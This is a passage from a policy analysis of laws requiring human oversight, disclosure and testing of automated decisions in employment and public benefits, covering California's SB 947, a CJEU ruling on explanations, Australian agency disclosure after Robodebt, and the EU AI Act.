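Workers can't sue under the law themselves. The state's labour commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). The civil penalty is US$500 per violation. If a proper review costs an employer US$50 in staff time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above one in ten. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so a large employer that ignored the law altogether would risk much more.

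Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with CVs, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as pay rises and dismissals. A fifth of these managers, or 12% of all those surveyed, let AI make final decisions without human input. The survey doesn't show how many workers lost their jobs this way.

A coalition of business groups told the committee that the bill would cover low-risk software, expose even the smallest employers to costly litigation, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. SHRM supports human oversight in principle but feared extensive paperwork and legal risk for employers acting in good faith. These worries are reasonable because the law leaves two key words undefined. They applied more strongly to the June version, which required an investigation and the release of much more data.

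The most quoted cost estimate, up to US$1 billion, comes from CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, and is for an earlier bill, Senate Bill 7. CalChamber also complained that the bill covered even simple scheduling software. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements". Senate Bill 947 dropped the duties to notify job applicants and to notify workers before using a system. Those duties would have applied to far more people than discipline does.

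Suppose a company with 10,000 employees issues 2,000 warnings a year based mainly on software output. If reviewing each warning takes half an hour and staff time costs US$60 an hour, the reviews cost US$60,000 a year, or US$6 per employee. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, also tells them to list their automated tools, check their vendor contracts and document every review. Those tasks cost a small firm more per worker, and the law applies to employers of every size.

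### A right to know why

A human check does little for a worker or customer who can't tell what went wrong. The GDPR therefore gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains what that means, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

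The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could make sense of it. The court suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. For example, the company could tell her that she would have passed if her income had been €200 higher, or if she had had one fewer late payment. She could then check whether the late payment was hers.

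Trade secrets don't automatically override this right. A company that wants to keep something secret has to give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right. Houston's teachers could have used such a rule to challenge their secret scores.

The word "actually" should rule out reasons that a language model invents. A company could still meet the court's standard by rerunning the case with one fact changed at a time to see whether the decision changes.

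Getting the explanation can take years. The Austrian customer won a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, then went back to court because the company still hadn't explained the decision. The Uber drivers had the same experience. Few people will go through two lawsuits over a €10 phone contract, so the right to an explanation depends heavily on regulators and on unions or charities that can pay for test cases.

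### Disclosure by public agencies

People can only ask for an explanation if they know that software made the decision. Australia's social security law has allowed computers to make any decision an official could make since 2001. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) found similar powers in 64 statutes, and in October 2025 it checked the websites of the 23 agencies that hold them. According to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the agencies had published the following in the information that the Act requires:

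| What the agency published | Agencies |
|---|---|
| That it uses automated decisions | 4 |
| A mention of automated decisions, without confirming that it uses them | 9 |
| Nothing on the subject | 10 |

None of the agencies had published a policy on automated decisions. The four that disclosed using them were the Australian tax office, Services Australia, and the health and veterans' affairs departments, according to ACS's *Govt agencies fall short on automation transparency*.

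The compliance rate is unknown because an agency may have the power to automate decisions and not use it, and the OAIC didn't ask the 23 agencies whether they used it. Four disclosed that they did, and news reports and other outside evidence suggested that two more probably did. The rate could be anywhere from 17%, if all 23 agencies were automating decisions, to two-thirds, if only those six were.

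More worryingly, even the four agencies that made disclosures weren't clear about how they used automation. The health department was one of them, and a year later the Ombudsman still called its aged care tool a black box.

Australian law already has a remedy that people could use more. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may not use an unpublished rule to disadvantage someone who could lawfully have avoided the harm had she known about the rule. Suppose an agency's software counts forms uploaded after 5 p.m. as a day late, but the agency never published this rule. A claimant who would have uploaded her form earlier had she known could argue that the agency can't penalise her, but she would first have to discover the rule.

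The OAIC didn't say how each agency had performed or criticise any individually. It plans to state in its guidelines that agencies should publish information about automated decisions. A separate duty in privacy law, which also covers businesses, is due to start in December 2026. The OAIC has been consulting on how much organisations must disclose, according to techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*.

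California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026).

### Tests before and during use

Mandatory testing can find a system's errors before it is used on people, whereas disclosure tells them that the system exists. The EU's AI Act classes AI used for hiring, promotion, dismissal and eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and design the systems so that people can supervise them. The Act expressly mentions automation bias. Employers and agencies that use such a system must have it supervised by people with the competence and authority to do so.

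The EU has postponed these rules, which would have applied from August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and member states agreed a new timetable in May, including for employment systems. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the final approval in June. The rules for hiring and benefits now start on 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet say whether companies follow them.

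Two features will limit what the Act achieves. The developer of a hiring tool can usually certify its own compliance, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. An EU country that copied Robodebt's averaging formula would therefore escape the high-risk duties that would apply if it used a carefully tested statistical model instead.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race every year, and to publish a summary. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit. It also doesn't require figures by age, so the audits wouldn't have produced the numbers that Derek Mobley's lawyers need.

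Researchers led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University looked for these summaries at 391 employers and found 18. As in Australia, the low number doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that publishes nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. The city can't tell which is true without inspecting the employer, so requiring employers to register every hiring tool, including those they consider exempt, would make the audit rule much easier to enforce.

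### Discrimination law when the federal government steps back

Discrimination law can apply to a biased system because of its results, whether or not a person approved each rejection. In the United States, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it in disparate-impact cases. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give these cases low priority. In a June 2026 memo, the federal government went further and argued that they conflict with the main law against job discrimination.

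Congress wrote disparate impact into that law in 1991, so a memo can't repeal it, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But unlike applicants, a government investigator can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit. The withdrawal therefore removes the enforcer best placed to obtain selection rates.

States can fill part of the gap. California's civil rights regulations on automated systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025, according to CDF Labor Law. They require employers to keep the data from such systems for four years, which may matter more than any new prohibition, since plaintiffs can't analyse records that no longer exist. The regulations also cover job applicants, whom Senate Bill 947 leaves out. Applicants in states without such rules have to rely on federal law.

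### Australia's missing framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission wanted general rules so that Australia wouldn't have to deal with each failed system separately. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services (recommendation 17.1) and that a body monitor and audit them (recommendation 17.2). The health department followed neither recommendation in aged care.

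Three years later the government was still planning the framework. In July 2026 it gave the job to the Attorney-General as one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Treating the framework as an AI matter risks leaving out most automated decisions in the federal government, which the Attorney-General's department has said come from "relatively simple rules-based systems". The EU's Act leaves out such systems too. Meanwhile, the government's 2026 legislation on disability budgets allows computers to make decisions that involve discretion.

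Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let people override software in high-risk cases, and give those affected a fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). Chaney argues that the government's planned fix for aged care covers only "clearly incorrect" results and does not cover other agencies. More than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but her respondents were probably not typical Australians, because people who answer an MP's survey on a subject tend to care about it already. The bill can't pass the House of Representatives without Labor votes.

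Recommendation 17.1 also called for agencies to publish their rules and algorithms. That might have ended Robodebt much earlier, because outside lawyers could have seen in 2015 that averaging was a problem. A faster review would have helped individuals but probably not stopped the scheme, since the department carried on after losing at the tribunal. To prevent that, a law would have to require an agency that loses a case either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. The audit body in recommendation 17.2 would also need the power to suspend a system, since the Ombudsman could already investigate and was misled.

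### Would a duty of human review bring back the queues?

Requiring an official to consider every case can also hurt people by delaying decisions. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and gets 98% right, and a new law requires half an hour of human review for each. If the agency has staff for only 250 of the 500 hours this takes each day, the queue grows by 500 claims a day. After 100 working days, 50,000 people are waiting, about 49,000 of them for confirmation of a correct result. Some Americans who had a right to a human decision on their social security claim died before their hearing.

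This is a good argument against reviewing every decision, but a much weaker one against reviewing only refusals. If the agency refuses a tenth of the 1,000 claims, reviewing those refusals takes 50 hours a day, and it has more than enough staff for that. California's law similarly requires a human check before a warning or a dismissal but not before a pay rise. Article 22 doesn't distinguish favourable decisions from unfavourable ones, so an agency that automates approvals still has to find an exception that applies. Amending the article to exempt decisions that give a person everything she asked for would save officials' time without exposing anyone to an unreviewed refusal.

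Business groups are also right that people can make more biased decisions than software. But Article 22 doesn't stop an employer from using software such as the AI interviewer in the Philippines, as long as recruiters really weigh each interview before they decide.
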